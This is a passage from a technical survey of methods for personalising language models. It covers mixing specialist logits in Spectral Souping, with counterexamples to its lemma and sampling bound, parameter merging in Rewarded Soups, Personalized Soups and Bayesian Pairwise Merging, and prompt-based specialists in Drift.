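If the lemma holds, each specialist can be represented by a single vector of d numbers. A mixture can then exactly match a user's ideal policy whenever the user's vector is a weighted sum of the specialists' vectors, and d specialists are enough for every user if none of their vectors is a weighted sum of the others. Chow and colleagues expect a much smaller library to cover most needs in practice.

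The assumption about the last L steps is mild. Chow and colleagues justify it by the limit on how much text a model can take in, and any conversation shorter than that limit satisfies it. The assumption about rewards matters more and can be read in two ways. Chow and colleagues state it for any reward function, which, read literally, makes the lemma trivial. Q* assigns a number to each text and next token, so it could itself serve as a reward, and the assumption then makes it linear in the features. But representing every possible reward takes at least as many features as there are texts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion two-token texts, while a language model has only a few thousand features.

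On a more modest reading, only the K rewards in question are linear in the features. Then the lemma is false, as a small example shows. Let the vocabulary consist of three tokens with the values 1, 0 and −1, and let every response have two tokens. The reference model is uniform and β is 1. A text has one feature, the product of its tokens' values, and each token earns a reward equal to the feature of the text it completes. Both assumptions hold. After a first token with value x, the second token earns x, 0 or −x, so

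Q(x) = x + log((e^x + 1 + e^(−x))/3).

The three first tokens have Q-values of 1.31, 0 and −0.69. A linear function of the feature can't fit these values, because it would give opposite values to 1 and −1. Adding a constant doesn't help, because the three points don't lie on a straight line.

The proof goes wrong where it turns a sum into a single term. It relies on *Provable Representation with Efficient Planning for Partial Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which gives an exact linear representation of value functions for L-step decodable problems. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of an action is an average over what might follow, and an average of linear functions is linear. But the soft value is the logarithm of an average of exponentials. Chow and colleagues replace a weighted sum of many exponentials of the features with one exponential, "for some" vector. In general,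 no such vector exists. For example, the average of e^x and e^(−x) is above 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, while e^(νx) can't be above 1 at both.

The algorithm doesn't require the lemma, although its performance guarantee depends on it. Chow and colleagues train low-rank adapters on all the intermediate layers, which lets each specialist change the features themselves rather than being restricted to the reference model's final features.

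### Training and mixing the specialists

Training the specialists requires a reward for every token, but the training data contain only judgements of whole responses. Chow and colleagues therefore collect K datasets, one per preference, in which each response has a label such as "good" or "bad". They describe two ways to learn from these labels. One fits the Q-function directly, with one loss that matches the labels and another that keeps Q and V consistent with the formula for V. This method requires training a second model for V.

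The other way, which they use, needs only pairs of responses and no model of V. The formulas above give

β log(π_k(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) = Q_k(s_t,a_t) − V_k(s_t) = r_k(s_t,a_t) + V_k(s_{t+1}) − V_k(s_t).

When this is summed over a response, the V_k terms of successive tokens cancel, leaving the total reward minus V_k of the prompt, which again drops out when two responses are compared. Each specialist can therefore train on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, as in direct preference optimisation. Because of the cancellation, a perfectly trained specialist also scores whole responses correctly, even though its Q-value for a single token includes later rewards.

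The base models are the 4-billion, 1-billion and 270-million-parameter versions of Gemma 3, Google's family of small open models. The adapters have rank 100. Chow and colleagues also suggest giving each layer's adapters their own mixture weights, which would raise the number of combinations of specialists from K to K^L, where L is the number of layers. But with 30 specialists and 30 layers, the system would have to learn 900 weights from a user's choices.

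When a new user arrives, the library stays fixed and the system learns λ by the convex regression, either in one go or after every choice. It can then produce text in two ways. The explicit method adds up the logits of all the specialists and draws a token from the result. The implicit method uses rejection sampling: it draws a token a from the reference model and decides at random whether to keep it, so that tokens the specialists favour survive more often. To decide, it computes

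R(a) = exp(Σ_k (λ_k/β) log(π_k(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))),

draws a number u uniformly between 0 and a constant M(s), and accepts the token if u is at most R(a). Otherwise it draws another token.

This gives the right probabilities if M(s) is at least as large as R(a) for every token, because each token's chance of acceptance is then R(a)/M(s). Chow and colleagues set

M(s) = exp(−Σ_k λ_k KL(π_ref ‖ π_k)/β)

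and call it an upper bound. But −KL(π_ref ‖ π_k) is the reference model's average of log(π_k/π_ref), so M(s) is the exponential of the average of log R(a), in other words the geometric mean of R. A mean lies below the largest value unless all the values are equal, and here they are equal only if the mixture is identical to the reference model. In every other case, M(s) is too small. The method then accepts all tokens with R(a) above M(s) with certainty, however far above it they are, and so doesn't favour the best ones enough.

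For example, suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, a single specialist gives them 90% and 10%, and λ = β = 1. Then R is 1.8 for the first token and 0.2 for the second, and M is √(1.8 × 0.2) = 0.6. The system always accepts the first token and accepts the second a third of the time, so the first token appears 75% of the time instead of the correct 90%. With M = 1.8, the acceptance rates would be 100% and 11%, and the first token would appear 90% of the time.

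There is little reason to look for a valid M, even though it is easy to find by taking the largest R(a) in the vocabulary. To get a specialist's probability for one token, the system has to run the specialist on the text so far, which also produces the logits for all the other tokens. It could then simply add up the specialists' logits. The formula for R(a) also divides λ_k by β, although the log-ratio already includes that division. With β = 0.1, the implicit method would weight the specialists ten times as strongly as the explicit method.

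### What the performance guarantee covers

Chow and colleagues prove, given their assumptions and the lemma, a limit on how much a user loses by getting a mixture instead of a model trained on the user's own reward. Let V*_w be the best achievable value for reward r_w, and V_λ the value of the mixture. Write v_k for the feature vector of reward r_k, q_k for that of specialist k's Q-function and q_w for that of the user's Q-function. In slightly simplified notation, the theorem is

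V*_w − V_λ ≤ C₁ ‖Σ_k (w_k − |λ_k|/Σ_j|λ_j|) v_k‖ + (β²/β′) Σ_k D_k max(0, −λ_k) + C₂ ‖q_w − (β/β′) Σ_k λ_k q_k‖.

The three terms stand for three kinds of error:

- The reward error compares the user's reward weights with the sizes of the mixture weights, rescaled to sum to one. The factor C₁ adds up the lengths of the feature vectors over a whole response, so this term tends to grow with the length of the answer.
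- The penalty for negative weights applies to every specialist that the mixture moves away from. D_k depends on the largest and smallest values of π_k/π_ref, and it becomes very large if the specialist nearly rules out a token that the reference model allows.
- The logit error is the part of the user's Q-function that the library can't reproduce. C₂ is the average length of the feature vector after one more token.

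A second inequality bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal policy and the mixture at each token by a multiple of the logit error alone. If the library can reproduce the user's Q-function exactly, that divergence is zero and the two policies are the same. The bound on the value may still be positive, because its other two terms remain. Chow and colleagues admit this and call the bound "not tight". In their introduction, however, they promise performance "arbitrarily close" to that of a model tuned for the user, which the theorem doesn't establish.

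The theorem also assumes different weights from the ones the algorithm finds. Its λ maximises the mixture's expected reward minus a penalty for diverging from the reference model. To find it, a developer would have to generate responses with many mixtures and score them with the user's true reward. The algorithm instead picks the λ that best predicts the user's choices between existing responses. Chow and colleagues don't connect the two sets of weights, which can differ even in sign.

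### Why averaging Q-functions can mislead

Suppose that one specialist favours brevity and another warmth, and that a user cares about both equally, so w = (0.5, 0.5). A response consists of an opening, A or B, and an ending. Opening A can lead to an ending that is very brief but cold or to one that is very warm but long. Opening B has only one ending, which is fairly brief and fairly warm. The openings earn no reward of their own:

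| Response | Brevity reward | Warmth reward | User's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, brief ending | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A, warm ending | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Let β be 1 and the reference model uniform at each step. For this user, both endings after A are worth 1, so Q_w(A) = 1.0, while Q_w(B) = 1.2. The best policy therefore favours B. For the brevity specialist, the endings after A are worth 2 and 0, so

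Q_1(A) = log(½e² + ½e⁰) = 1.43,

compared with 1.2 for B. The warmth specialist has the same two Q-values. Averaging them leaves 1.43 for A and 1.2 for B, so the mixture favours A.

The average is too high because one Q-value for A is calculated as if the response will probably continue with the brief ending, and the other as if it will probably continue with the warm one. But after A, the mixture picks each ending half of the time, and both are worth only 1 to the user.

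With β = 1, the damage is small. The mixture opens with A 56% of the time, compared with 45% for the best policy. With β = 0.1, the specialists' Q-value for A rises to 1.93 and the mixture opens with A 99.9% of the time, although the best policy opens with B 88% of the time. The user's average reward is then 1.0, compared with 1.1 under the reference model, which chooses between A and B at random, so in this case personalising makes the answers worse for the user.

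More feedback doesn't solve the problem. Whole-response scores are correct, so their differences match the reward differences in the table. If the user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the regression converges to λ = (0.5, 0.5) and predicts the choices as well as any model could. These weights describe the user correctly but are wrong for writing token by token. At β = 1, weights of about −0.43 on each specialist would reproduce the best policy exactly, but they would imply that the user dislikes both brevity and warmth.

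Mixing whole responses would avoid the problem, and *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) accordingly describes the step to token-by-token logits as an approximation.

Researchers in robotics met the same difficulty earlier. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) combined soft Q-functions to give robots new skills without retraining, and asked whether a correction could reduce the resulting bias. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, found an exact one. (Barreto is also one of the people behind Spectral Souping.) For weights that are nonnegative and sum to one, it reads, in the notation used here,

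Q_w(s,a) = Σ_k w_k Q_k(s,a) − C(s,a)
C(s,a) = −β log Σ_{a′} [∏_k π_k(a′|s′)^{w_k}] exp(−C(s′,a′)/β).

The correction C is zero if the specialists agree about everything that follows, and it grows with their disagreement. In the example, one specialist gives the two endings after A probabilities of 88% and 12%, and the other gives them 12% and 88%. The sum is 2 × √(0.88 × 0.12) = 0.65, so C is −log 0.65 = 0.43. Subtracting this from 1.43 gives the true value of 1.0. After B there is only one ending, so C is zero.

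Hunt and colleagues tested the correction on simulated tasks that resemble the example. One goal gave a reward of 1 in the first task only, another gave 1 in the second only, and a third gave 0.75 in both. After learning each task separately, an agent had to do well on the average of the two. A moving point, a robot arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant" did poorly with averaged Q-functions. With the correction, they generally headed for the third goal. Plain averaging worked well in a grid world when the two tasks were compatible, such as moving left and moving up.

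The same probably holds for writing. A reply can easily be both polite and accurate, so averaging should do little harm in that case. Averaging is riskier when preferences call for different structures, such as a table and a story, because the first few words commit the answer to one of them. Chow and colleagues don't include a correction, and adding one to their system would be hard. C depends on the weights and on everything the specialists might write later, so a developer would have to train another model to predict it. Hunt and colleagues did this for pairs of policies and warn that it gets harder with more policies.

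### Tests with simulated users

Chow and colleagues tested Spectral Souping on three tasks. The first uses UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with pairs of answers, each scored for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. They drew 30 sets of weights for the four scores, each set centred on one score, and trained one specialist on the preference labels that each set produced. As new users, they used publicly available reward models that had played no part in training the library. They kept only pairs on which preferences conflicted, which left 23,614 of the 60,829 training pairs and 401 of the 985 test pairs.

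In the second task, the system helps a user create images. In each of five turns, it rewrites the user's request as four more detailed prompts and shows 16 pictures in four columns, one column per prompt. The user then picks a column. The 32 specialists learned from simulated users that judged each turn separately. The five test users were models that judged the whole session, for example by how beautiful the images were or how well they fitted the request. This is a harder test than one in which the test users only weight the specialists' training goals differently, because the test users' goals were of a different kind.

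The third task is coaching people who sleep badly. Language models played the clients, using profiles based on data from 68 real people. The 15 specialists correspond to low, medium and high levels of five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Each specialist learned from 1,000 pairs of ten-turn conversations. Five versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, simulated the test users and graded conversations on tone, understanding of the client and quality of the advice.

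For comparison, Chow and colleagues trained a separate model for each test user with RLHF, which they treat as a practical upper limit. They also ran three cheaper methods: Personalized Soups, which merges the specialists' parameters; PAD, which adjusts token probabilities during writing according to a vector of preference rewards; and a variant of PAD that learns how to reweight them. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the test users, were as follows:

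| Task | Specialists | Share of per-user RLHF performance | Library size at which performance drops sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 30 | 83% | 7 |
| Image prompts | 32 | 88% | 5 |
| Sleep coaching | 15 | 72% | 13 |

Both ways of mixing beat the three methods that need less computation. Explicit mixing did slightly better than implicit mixing in several settings, which Chow and colleagues attribute to the implicit method's "sampling approximations". Rejection sampling is exact when M(s) is valid, so the faulty constant may be part of the reason. On the image and coaching tasks, Spectral Souping also adapted faster than the other methods for every test user.

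The percentages are hard to interpret because the listed baselines include neither the reference model nor an equal mixture for all users. If an unpersonalised model reached 75% of the RLHF score, 83% would mean that mixing achieved about a third of the possible improvement. If it reached 40%, mixing would have achieved over 70%. Chow and colleagues also say that the percentages confirm their theoretical bounds, but they don't report the size of the three error terms, so we can't tell from the results whether the bound holds.

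The advantage over Personalized Soups is more informative, because Chow and colleagues tuned that method's weights too. They conclude that specialists should be combined through their Q-functions rather than their parameters. But to get this advantage, Spectral Souping has to run up to 32 specialists for every token. Shen and colleagues merged parameters in their later test of the weight-fitting step, so their results aren't evidence for or against mixing logits.

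No real person chose between answers in any of the three tasks. The 68 people behind the coaching profiles contributed data about their sleep and health, not their opinions of the coach. A reward model can label thousands of pairs by the same standard, whereas people tire and change their minds. These results are therefore better evidence that the library can express varied preferences than that a few dozen human choices would be enough to find them. There were also few test users. Chow and colleagues mention five for UltraFeedback in their main text and eight in their appendix, and it isn't clear how many the 83% refers to.

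### How many specialists a library needs

Chow and colleagues tested how performance depends on library size by removing randomly chosen specialists one at a time and averaging the results. Performance fell steadily on all three tasks, then dropped sharply at the sizes in the table. The largest model lost performance more gradually than the smaller ones. Chow and colleagues suggest that its features capture more meaning, so each specialist can express more.

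They also relate the thresholds to the complexity of each task, since UltraFeedback has four scores and the image task has five categories of preference. Random removal may account for part of the threshold on UltraFeedback. If the 30 specialists divide about evenly among the four scores, a random selection of seven will leave at least one score without a specialist 39% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a random selection of fifteen. A developer who deliberately keeps a specialist for each score might therefore need fewer than seven.

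On the coaching task, losing two or three of the 15 specialists was enough to cause the drop. Chow and colleagues attribute this to the more varied and complex feedback. Another possible reason is that the specialists cater to personality types, while the graders looked for good coaching. When no specialist matches what a user wants, the mixture has to approximate it from many partly relevant ones, so losing any of them lowers performance. This mismatch would also fit the 72%, the lowest of the three results. If so, adding a few specialists trained on supportive tone or realistic goals might help more than adding more personality specialists.

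## Merging model parameters: from Rewarded Soups to Bayesian Pairwise Merging

Spectral Souping has to run every specialist for each token it writes. Parameter merging is cheaper, because it averages the specialists' parameters once per user and then runs a single model:

θ(λ) = λ_1θ_1 + … + λ_Kθ_K.

Here θ_k is the list of all of specialist k's parameters, and the weights sum to one. Two systems from 2023, Rewarded Soups and Personalized Soups, merge specialists in preferences this way, but the user or the developer has to supply the weights. Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, estimates the weights from the user's comparisons.

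### Why averaging parameters can work

A network's outputs aren't linear in its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one, and usually does if they were trained separately from scratch. But *Model soups* (2022) showed that averaging the parameters of several models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network, with different training settings, can produce a model that performs better than the best of them. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) extended this to models fine-tuned on different rewards.

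Their explanation uses a linear approximation. Let f be one of the network's outputs, such as the logit of a token. Near the merged parameters, f is almost linear, so moving from the merge to specialist k changes f by about the gradient times the change in parameters. Because the merge is the weighted average of the specialists, these changes cancel when summed with the same weights. The merged model's output is therefore close to the weighted average of the specialists' outputs, with an error that grows as the square of the distance between the specialists. For example, take f(θ) = θ² and two equally weighted specialists. If they are at 1.0 and 1.2, the merge gives 1.1² = 1.21 and the average output is 1.22. If they are at 0 and 2, the merge gives 1 and the average output is 2, so ten times the distance makes the error a hundred times as large.

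The same argument works whether f is a logit or a probability, so parameter merging, log-linear mixing and probability mixing all give nearly the same model when the specialists are close together. The choice between them matters only when the specialists are further apart.

A shared start helps keep them close but doesn't guarantee it. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) gives constant gradients during training as one sufficient condition, since they would make the model's outputs exactly linear in its parameters. *Model soups* found that models tuned at a high learning rate ended up far from the start and often had to be left out of the average. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models tuned from one start can settle in a few separate basins, which are regions of good performance with worse models in between.

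Rame and colleagues tested merging on LLaMA-7B, a small open language model. For summaries, they trained one specialist on a reward for completeness and another on a reward for factual accuracy. They compared merges of the two with models trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards, which takes a new training run for each set of weights. The merges did about as well with only two training runs. The scores measure how far each group of models fell short of an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles the merges scored 0.367 and the separately trained models 0.340. On Reddit posts the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. In a test on image captions, averaging two models' outputs worked better than averaging their parameters but took twice the computation.

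Merging did worse when the rewards conflicted strongly. For captions, direct training beat merging when one of the rewards was METEOR, a word-matching metric, because optimising for it lowered the other scores. Part of the problem is that a merge applies the same λ to every parameter. If one reward is very sensitive to some parameters and the other reward to different ones, the best model would take each parameter mainly from the specialist whose reward depends on it more. Rame and colleagues bound the loss from merging for rewards that fall off quadratically around their specialists. Suppose a user cares equally about two rewards, and each specialist beats the other by the same margin on its own reward. If the sensitivities differ by at most a factor of 2, the loss is at most 3% of that margin. With a factor of 10, it can be 17%.

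### Personalized Soups

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) trained six specialists in three opposed pairs. The pairs were answers for a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or informative answers, and friendly or unfriendly answers. Each simulated user picked one preference from each pair, so there were eight kinds of user, and no merge had to combine opposites. GPT-4 supplied the training comparisons by judging answers to 10,000 prompts on one preference at a time. Reinforcement learning with LoRA adapters then turned Tulu-7B, a model based on LLaMA-7B, into the specialists.

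The main competing method was Prompted-MORL, a single model trained on all eight combinations. It receives the user's three preferences in the prompt and is trained to maximise the average of the three corresponding rewards. The number of combinations doubles with each new pair of preferences, so ten pairs would give 1,024 combinations but need only 20 specialists.

GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared six methods two at a time, judging the answers against the assigned preferences. The average win rates, leaving out ties, were as follows:

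| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Tulu-7B | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Imitating answers that GPT-4 preferred | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |

In direct comparisons between the top two methods, merging and Prompted-MORL, GPT-4 preferred the merged models by 174 wins to 154, and the crowdworkers preferred Prompted-MORL by 86 to 67. Both margins are small enough to be due to chance. The crowdworkers' ranking is also uncertain because the win counts in the appendix don't match the main table for several pairs of methods. Average win rates calculated from the appendix counts put imitation first with 57.5%, followed by Prompted-MORL with 57.2% and merging with 54.2%.

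Merging has a clearer advantage when the developer wants to add preferences. Jang and colleagues added a sassy and a sarcastic style, which raised the number of combinations to 16. They had to retrain Prompted-MORL on all 16, while merging only required training two more specialists. GPT-4 preferred the merged models to Prompted-MORL in 59% of decided comparisons.

### Reward weights are not always the best merging weights

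Jang and colleagues set the merging weights λ directly from the user's stated preferences. The theory behind merging doesn't justify this step. Rame and colleagues show that if no other model can improve on the merges in one reward without losing on another, then for each user who wants to maximise a weighted sum of the rewards, some λ is optimal. They don't show that this λ equals the user's reward weights w.

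The simplest case makes the difference visible. Suppose each reward falls off quadratically around its specialist, R_k(θ) = R_k(θ_k) − h_k‖θ − θ_k‖², where h_k is how steeply it falls. Setting the derivative of Σ_k w_kR_k to zero gives

λ_k ∝ w_kh_k.

If a user cares equally about two rewards and the first falls off four times as steeply, the best merging weights are (0.8, 0.2) instead of (0.5, 0.5). The best merging weights λ equal the user's weights w for every user only if all the rewards are equally steep. Rame and colleagues found that λ = w was close to optimal in their captioning test, but the gap has been larger on other tasks. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) tried many merging weights on each prompt and kept the best. For a user with weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6 on three rewards, this raised the reward by 7.3% on an assistant task and by 19.2% on summaries, compared with setting λ = w.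 A practical rule would achieve less, because it couldn't see the scores before choosing the weights.

*Bone Soups* (2025) trains its specialists on mixtures of rewards, so it sets λ = B⁻¹w instead of λ = w, where B is the matrix of those mixtures. If one specialist trained on a 70/30 mixture and the other on 30/70, a user who wants 60/40 gets weights of 0.75 and 0.25. This corrects for the training mixtures, but it still assumes that averaging parameters has the same effect as averaging rewards.

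BPM uses its estimate of w directly as λ. The claim that its merge becomes optimal with enough data therefore depends partly on the assumption that λ = w is best, and the captioning test described earlier is evidence against that assumption.

### Averaging LoRA factors or full updates

The specialists in these systems are often LoRA adapters, each of which adds a product BA to a matrix of the base model. A developer can average these products, as in the linear merge formula at the start, or average the factors B and A separately and multiply the averages.

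For two adapters with weights λ and 1 − λ, *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) expands the product of the averaged factors as

λ²B₁A₁ + (1 − λ)²B₂A₂ + λ(1 − λ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the specialists' own updates are multiplied by 0.64 and 0.04, so a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1. The last term combines one specialist's B with the other's A, which were not trained together. With 29 equal weights, each specialist's own update is multiplied by 1/841 instead of 1/29.

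The harm depends on how similar the factors are. If all the adapters share the same A, the two methods agree exactly. But many pairs of factors give the same product, since multiplying B by an invertible matrix and A by that matrix's inverse leaves BA unchanged. Two adapters can therefore make similar changes to the model and still have factors that cancel when averaged. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) avoids this by rotating the factors into a common orientation before averaging them. In *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), averaging the factors separately typically lowered performance on eight vision tasks by more than 10% on average.

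Averaging the factors keeps the merged adapter small, whereas averaging the full updates of 29 adapters of rank 16 can give an update of rank 464, which takes 29 times as much storage as one adapter. Shen and colleagues average the factors in their main experiments, and this did little harm in their libraries. When they compared the two methods using BPM's weights from 500 comparisons, simulated users preferred the full-update merge in 49.8% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 57.5% for captions and 53.0% for stories.

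### How BPM estimates the weights

BPM scores answers with the reward functions that the specialists were trained on, instead of the specialists' implicit rewards. It first puts every reward on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For each comparison, it then divides the vector of reward differences by its largest absolute entry, so (0.5, −0.25, 0.1) becomes d = (1, −0.5, 0.2).

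This keeps the direction of the difference but discards its size. Two nearly identical answers with differences of (0.05, −0.025, 0.01) give the same d, so BPM predicts that the user will choose between them as consistently as between two very different answers. The probability of choosing the first answer is σ(w·d/τ), where w lies on the simplex and the temperature τ sets the amount of noise.

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution over the values that are plausible before any feedback. BPM's prior for w is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to the product of all the w_k^(s−1). Each weight has a prior mean of 1/K, and s controls the spread. When s is 1, all weight vectors are equally likely, and when it is smaller, the prior favours vectors with a few large weights. Shen and colleagues set s from the correlations between the rewards, without using any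 user's choices, and got 0.20 for radiology, 0.25 for captions and 0.99 for stories. The prior for τ favours noisy choices. At its median of 2, even the most one-sided pair gets a predicted probability of only 62%.

The merging weights are the mean of the posterior, which is proportional to the prior times the probability of the user's choices. With no feedback, every specialist has the same weight, which gives the uniform merge. The method adjusts these weights cautiously. For example, with two specialists, a uniform prior on their weights and τ fixed at 1, one choice with d = (1, −1) moves the posterior mean only from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.58, 0.42). Maximum likelihood, which ignores the prior, would move the weights to (1, 0).

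The prior also determines any part of w that the comparisons don't constrain. Shen and colleagues prove that, given the part of w in the directions spanned by the comparisons, the rest has the same distribution under the posterior as under the prior. For example, if two rewards give the same score difference between the responses in every pair, the posterior mean splits the sum of their weights equally, while maximum likelihood could return any split. Weights in unobserved directions can still shift indirectly because all the weights must sum to one. If the comparisons raise one weight to 0.9, the others must sum to 0.1.

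### Win rates over uniform merging

Shen and colleagues built three libraries. The first has 29 specialists in summarising radiology reports, based on the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, with rewards for word overlap, clinical accuracy and form. The second has 21 specialists in writing image captions, and the third has 16 in writing short stories, with rewards such as coherence, surprise and imagery.

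Language models simulated six users for radiology, six for captions and seven for stories, each following a written description. The users included a ward clinician who disliked omissions, an emergency doctor who wanted the urgent conclusion first, and a children's librarian. Each simulated user saw every pair in both orders, and the feedback included only choices that stayed the same, so it was more consistent than a real person's would be. The same model with the same description later judged the results on new inputs.

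After 100 comparisons, BPM's models beat the uniform merge in 91.7% of decided cases for radiology, 77.1% for captions and 64.3% for stories. These rates exclude ties and cases where the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers. Counting those cases as half a win lowers the rates to 76.5%, 71.9% and 58.6%. Even after ten comparisons, BPM's models had an advantage in all three tasks.

The uniform merge may also be a weak baseline. For radiology, BPM's win rate against the base model with no specialists was only 76.8%. But the gain over uniform merging doesn't depend on one training method. Shen and colleagues trained two more radiology libraries, one with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm and one with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and BPM beat the uniform merges of these libraries in 93.9% and 77.7% of decided cases, respectively.

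### Comparing the estimators

Against other ways of using the same feedback, BPM did much less well. The table gives its win rate in decided cases after 100 and 500 comparisons, so a figure below 50% means that simulated users preferred the other method:

| Opponent | Radiology (100 / 500) | Captions (100 / 500) | Stories (100 / 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform merge | 91.7 / 88.4 | 77.1 / 78.7 | 64.3 / 76.1 |
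| Ridge regression | 74.9 / 84.1 | 72.1 / 75.3 | 57.3 / 71.5 |
| Weights guessed from the user's description | 59.6 / 81.9 | 72.0 / 76.2 | 58.9 / 72.4 |
| Written principles inferred from the choices | 74.4 / 88.6 | 48.2 / 59.5 | 44.0 / 52.6 |
| Maximum likelihood | 28.4 / 43.9 | 44.7 / 45.4 | 43.4 / 46.3 |
| Adapted Spectral Souping | 24.3 / 50.2 | 15.6 / 19.2 | 33.2 / 33.7 |
| DPO for each user | 37.9 / 57.6 | 7.9 / 16.0 | 36.1 / 49.0 |

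Maximum likelihood uses the same model of the user's choices as BPM but without priors, and its merges won in all six settings. The adapted Spectral Souping estimator, the l1-constrained fit that allows negative weights, won in five and tied in the sixth.

Negative weights don't work with factor averaging, so Shen and colleagues merged full updates for Spectral Souping. To check whether this explained its success, they merged full updates for BPM too. BPM's win rates after 100 comparisons barely changed, at 27.1% for radiology, 16.9% for captions and 34.7% for stories, so Spectral Souping's advantage must come from its weights.

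BPM's prior is a likely cause, since it pulls the weights towards a uniform merge that users dislike. Another control supports this explanation. Shen and colleagues moved the maximum-likelihood weights part of the way towards uniform, choosing the distance that best predicted held-out choices. After 100 comparisons, plain maximum likelihood had beaten BPM in 55.3% of decided cases for captions and 56.6% for stories. The adjusted weights did so in only 41.9% and 44.5%, even though they predicted users' choices better.

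DPO trained a new adapter on each user's comparisons and beat BPM in all three tasks with 100 of them. For captions, it won 92% of decided cases. A shortage of data is therefore a weaker reason than it seems to choose a library over a private model for each user, at least when the feedback is this consistent. BPM's caution might help with people's noisier choices, but Shen and colleagues didn't test that. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. For radiology after 500 comparisons, BPM won 55% against DPO with the original judge and 83% with GPT-5-mini. For captions, BPM's win rate was about 15% with both judges.

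### Stability and uncertainty

BPM's weights depend less on which comparisons are sampled than maximum-likelihood weights do. With 25 radiology comparisons, the average l1 distance between weights fitted to different samples was 0.11 for BPM and 1.00 for maximum likelihood. With 100 comparisons, the distances were 0.47 for BPM and 0.81 for maximum likelihood.

Stability alone is a poor measure of quality, though, because a method that ignored the feedback and always returned equal weights would have a distance of zero. BPM's distance for radiology rose from 0.07 with ten comparisons to 0.47 with 100, then fell to 0.24 with 500. The stability with ten comparisons therefore reflects the prior. The later fall is partly due to overlap between the samples of 500, which were drawn from a pool of at most 1,000 pairs per task and so shared many comparisons.

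BPM also quantifies the uncertainty in its estimates. In simulations, Shen and colleagues drew true weights from BPM's own prior and checked how often its 90% intervals for w/τ contained the true values. The intervals did so 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Intervals from the prior alone, without any feedback, were slightly narrower and contained the true values 89.8% and 89.9% of the time. Exact Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average whenever the true values come from the prior, so the test mostly confirms that the calculation works.

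When the fitted prior had twice the correct value of s, nominal 90% intervals for w contained the true weights only 71% to 77% of the time. Across all settings tested, with up to 100 comparisons, the average intervals for w were 92% to 100% as wide as the prior's. The posterior mean can move enough to change the model's answers while the individual weights remain almost as uncertain as before.

### Retraining and a human check

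Shen and colleagues also tested BPM's weights separately from the merge. They took the weights inferred for the ward clinician and the emergency doctor after 500 comparisons, used each set to combine the 29 rewards into one, and trained a new model on each combined reward. The clinician preferred the resulting model to one trained with equal weights in 98% of decided cases, and the doctor did so in 85%. Each also preferred their own model to the other's at least 98% of the time. The inferred weights therefore contain information about what these users want.

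The retrained models won 59% of decided cases against BPM's merges for the clinician and 49% for the doctor. The clinician's figure has a confidence interval from 36% to 77%, so neither result shows that retraining is better. For these two users, merging may have performed almost as well as retraining with the same weights.

The simulated tastes are sensitive to wording. Shen and colleagues picked six pairs of users with contrasting tastes, and in every pair each user preferred the model fitted to their own choices. When the descriptions given to the judge were paraphrased, this held for only five pairs. In the sixth, the ward clinician preferred the clinician's own model in 34.5% of decided cases.

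In the only human test, one of the authors chose captions in two roles, first as an editor of children's picture books and then as a magazine editor. BPM fitted one model to 100 choices and the other to 89. The author then judged new captions without knowing which model had written them. The picture-book model beat the uniform merge by 44 to 8, with 48 ties, and the magazine model beat it by 84 to 7, with 9 ties. In each role, the author also preferred the matching model to the other, by 89 to 5 and 93 to 3. The author knew the hypothesis and was following a written description, not personal taste. The crowdworkers in the Personalized Soups study also judged answers by assigned preferences rather than their own.

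## Drift: a library made from prompts

The logit mixing and parameter merging methods described so far require training each specialist. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids this training by giving one small language model a different instruction for each preference, such as "You are an emotional AI assistant." The same model serves as 41 specialists, and adding another takes one more sentence of instruction.

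### Scoring an answer with two prompts

Write c_k for the instruction that names attribute k, and c_0 for a neutral one, "You are an AI assistant." The attribute's score for a response is

s_k(x,y) = log π(y|x,c_k) − log π(y|x,c_0).

Kim and colleagues call this differential prompting. Suppose a sympathetic reply has a log-probability of −42 under the emotional instruction and −45 under the neutral one, while a matter-of-fact reply has −50 and −49. Subtracting the neutral value from the emotional one gives scores of 3 and −1, so Δ is 4 if the user picks the sympathetic reply. The emotional value alone would be a poor score because a log-probability falls with every extra token and every rare word. The subtraction removes most of that effect.

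This is the implicit reward from earlier, apart from the factor β, so a prompted model is formally a specialist, optimal for the reward its own log-ratio defines. But nothing guarantees that this reward matches the label. A specialist trained on comparisons collected for brevity is tied to somebody's judgement of what is brief, whereas a prompted specialist depends on what a model with one or two billion parameters does when told to be concise, or to be "hedonist" or "myopic", which are also on the list.

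### Steering a larger model

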